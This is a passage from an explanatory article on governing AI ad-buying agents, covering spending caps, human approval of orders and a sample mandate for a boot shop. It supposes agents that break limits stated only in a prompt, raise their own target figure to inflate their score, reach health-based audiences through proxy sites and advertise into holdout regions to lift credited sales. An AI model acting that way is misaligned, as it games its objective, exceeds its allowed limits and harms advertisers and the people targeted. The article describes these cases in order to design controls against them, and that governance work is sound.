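A cap on total spending also fails to prevent some expensive mistakes. Henry Webster of the agency Kelly Scott Madison (KSM) described the fear that an agent might "blow a quarter's worth of budget in a weekend". If the plan covers a quarter and limits only the total, the agent could do that without breaking the rules. A daily limit, or a new plan each week, would prevent it. The shop also needs a maximum price for each format. If the agent agrees to pay $120 per thousand ads instead of $12, an $18,000 order still matches the planned spending but buys 150,000 ads instead of 1.5 million.

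The prompt should still contain the limits, because an agent that knows them will waste less time on orders the system refuses. The prompt is also the only practical place for some instructions, such as avoiding jokes about mountain accidents. But advertisers should assume that the agent will sometimes break any limit that exists only in the prompt, and ask whether they could accept that.

### What firms were doing in 2026

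Bayer uses spending caps for a different purpose from the one Webster had in mind. Its caps are meant to stop its software from relying so heavily on established data partners that it holds back tests with new ones. Glenniss Richards, who runs digital media activation there, gave no amounts. If the cap were 70% of the data budget, for example, 30% would remain for other partners, however strongly the agent favoured the established ones. This is a good use of a hard limit because it protects testing with new partners, which the agent's objective leaves out.

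Bayer also removes identifying details from data before using it in a campaign. Richards said she wants "a person overseeing the bot", which is less specific than a rule about who must sign off on what. AdCP would require human review if Bayer bought through it and declared its campaigns as pharmaceutical advertising.

KSM has an internal agent called "the librarian", which maintains each client's brand voice and gives other agents the right acronyms and campaign names. This can prevent mistakes caused by missing context, but the librarian isn't described as having any power over spending, so it doesn't address Webster's fear. At Butler/Till, the settings vary by client. That takes more work than one agency-wide rule, but a drug company and a boot shop have different margins and legal requirements, so a single rule would probably be too loose for one or too strict for the other.

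Agents have mostly had limited jobs. In AdExchanger's *The Ad Context Protocol aims to make sense of agentic ad demand*, a PubMatic executive named Dozeman said agents were testing and executing "aspects of an overall campaign". Those being tested included planning, audience analysis, buying and troubleshooting. He expected agents to connect these stages eventually. Mistakes may then become harder to catch, because fewer people will see the result of one stage before the next begins.

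These anecdotes show what practitioners worry about, but none includes a count of wrong orders or money lost, and Webster was describing a fear rather than something that had happened. A firm will have to collect its own figures to decide how large a cap should be.

### Whether a person should approve every step

The best argument for having a person approve every order at first is that it lets the firm estimate the agent's error rate. If a careful reviewer checks 300 orders and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 1% (a common rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of cases). That gives the firm some basis for letting the agent place similar orders alone, but 300 good display orders are weak evidence about a television booking.

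A person may also notice a problem that no rule covers, such as a cheerful hiking ad booked for the week after a fatal avalanche. And someone at the company has to be able to explain a purchase to the client or a regulator.

The argument against having a person review every order is partly about cost. Suppose an agent proposes 200 orders a week, 180 for about $50 and 20 for about $2,000, and one order in 100 is a mistake that wastes the whole amount. A reviewer who takes three minutes per order and is paid $40 an hour would spend ten hours a week on them, which costs $2 per order.

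| Orders | Cost of reviewing them all | Expected loss without review |
|---|---|---|
| 180 small orders | $360 | $90 |
| 20 large orders | $40 | $400 |

Reviewing the small orders costs four times as much as it could save, and reviewing the large ones costs a tenth of what it could save. But these figures cover only the advertiser's money. A $50 order that targets people by illness may deserve more attention than a $2,000 order for a news site.

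Approvals also slow the agent down. A seller holds a price only until a stated time, and the governance agent's approval expires too, so an order that waits over the weekend may have to start again. Butler/Till's system received five packages from Yahoo almost immediately, but much of the time saved is lost if they then wait days for a person to approve them. Delay is most harmful when ads need to be stopped, so an agent that detects a broken order page should be able to pause the ads immediately.

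The more serious problem is that reviewers start approving orders by habit. With one mistake in 100, the reviewer sees 198 good orders a week and two bad ones, and will start to click faster. A 99% approval rate looks the same whether the reviewer reads every order or none. The firm can test this by adding a few deliberately bad orders each month and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer misses half, the approvals provide much less protection than someone reading the log would assume, and the firm would probably do better to send fewer, better-chosen requests.

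### A sample mandate

The following mandate is an illustration for the boot shop, and no firm is known to use it as a template. The shop's monthly advertising budget is $60,000, with $30,000 for search, $18,000 for video and $12,000 for display. It makes $30 on each pair before advertising costs.

The agent's objective is to make as much profit as possible from sales that the ads caused. For each channel, it estimates this profit as $30 × credited sales × the incremental share from the latest holdout experiment, minus ad spending. It may spend at most $60,000 a month and $3,000 a day.

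| Decision | Can the shop undo it? | Does the objective register the harm? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent decides freely** | | | |
| Bids, times and choice of approved ads on listed sites | Yes, from the next auction | Mostly | The shop |
| Pausing an ad | Yes | Only partly, since missed sales are invisible | The shop |
| **Within a tolerance** | | | |
| Moving up to $6,000 a month between channels, in total | The plan, but not money already spent | Mostly, after a delay | The shop |
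| Trying unlisted sites of an approved type, up to $3,000 a month | The choice of site, but not money already spent | Partly | The shop |
| **Only after asking** | | | |
| Buying a new type of site, such as children's channels | Only partly, if people connect the brand with bad content | No | The shop and the audience |
| Changing the target, margin or incremental share | The setting, but not money already spent | No, because the change alters the score itself | The shop |
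| Making a new product claim | Not for people who have already bought | No, and a false claim may raise the score | Customers |
| Giving customer data to another company | No | No | Customers |
| **Never** | | | |
| Targeting people by health, race, religion or close substitutes for them | No | No, and it may raise the score | The people targeted or left out |
| Showing ads in the holdout regions, or ending the test early | No | No, and credited sales may rise | The shop |
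| Exceeding the spending limits or editing this mandate | Usually not | Only partly | The shop |

The agent has the most freedom over decisions where a mistake costs the shop little money, shows up in the results and stops having an effect as soon as the agent reverses it. Asking a person about these decisions would mostly add delay.

The $6,000 tolerance for moving money is based on what the shop could afford to lose before anyone looks at the results. If the agent moved that much to a useless channel, the shop would lose the margin on 200 pairs of boots. The limit applies to the total change from the approved split rather than to each move, so the agent can't shift $1,000 every day until display has no budget left. Guaranteed bookings need a tighter rule, because cancelling them may bring a penalty. A tolerance can also be set on ROAS, as in Google's exploration feature, though a small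 percentage drop in ROAS can take away a large share of profit.

The $3,000 for unlisted sites is 5% of the budget, in line with ANA's suggestion for finding new sites. It covers sites of a familiar kind, such as another walking magazine. A children's channel or a chatbot is a different kind of place, and the agent can learn little from its magazine data about how an ad there will look to people. If the test goes well, a person can add the new type to the list.

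An agent that can change the target can improve its score without improving anything else, so the change isn't harmless just because anyone can reverse it. Suppose the latest test found that 40% of credited sales were incremental, making each credited sale worth $12 to the shop. If the agent could enter 80% instead, the same sale would count as $24, and the agent would bid up to twice as much for it. The agent may recommend a new figure and explain why, but a person should enter it.

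Product claims and customer data are on the "ask" list because mistakes with them harm other people. If an ad wrongly calls boots "waterproof", withdrawing the claim doesn't help someone who has already bought them, and nobody can reliably recall a customer list once another company has copied it. The agent may choose among claims that somebody has checked against the product record, but it may not publish new ones to see whether they sell. For customer data, a manager's approval isn't enough if the customers never agreed to that use, so the person the agent asks must know the privacy rules.

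The ban on sensitive audiences is hard to apply. The agent might find that people who read about diabetes often buy wide boots, and targeting them would score well on an objective based on profit. It could reach the same people without using the word "diabetes" by choosing sites about blood sugar, so the ban includes close substitutes. No list of forbidden terms will cover every substitute, so a person has to review the audiences from time to time. The ban also can't be the same for every advertiser. A company that makes footwear for people with diabetes has a good reason to advertise on those sites, and its mandate might allow this after a legal review while still forbidding the use of individuals' health data.

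The agent needs to be banned completely from advertising to the holdout group because it always has an incentive to do so. If 10% of customers live in regions without ads, opening those regions gives the agent about 11% more people to sell to. Its credited sales would probably rise, and no report would show a loss. But the shop would lose the comparison it uses to work out what those sales are worth. If the incremental share had meanwhile fallen from 40% to 20%, the agent would go on valuing each credited sale at $12 when it was worth $6. The shop couldn't recover the lost weeks of data, so it would have to start the test again.

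AdCP's campaign plan can include the monthly budget, the channel split and the threshold for moving money, and its site lists can specify where the ads run. The shop could add the rule about holdout regions as a custom restriction, but it would be safer to exclude those regions in the settings of every ad account and give the agent no permission to change them. Similarly, denying the agent access to a customer list prevents it from sending the list out. The rules about new claims and sensitive audiences require more judgment, so they need both an automatic check and a person who reads a sample.

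After three months, the shop should have enough orders on record to reconsider some of these limits. If the agent's moves between channels have generally made money, the shop could raise the $6,000 tolerance to $10,000. Those profits would not be a reason to relax the rules on claims, customer data or sensitive audiences, because an agent can be profitable while harming people whose losses don't appear in its results.
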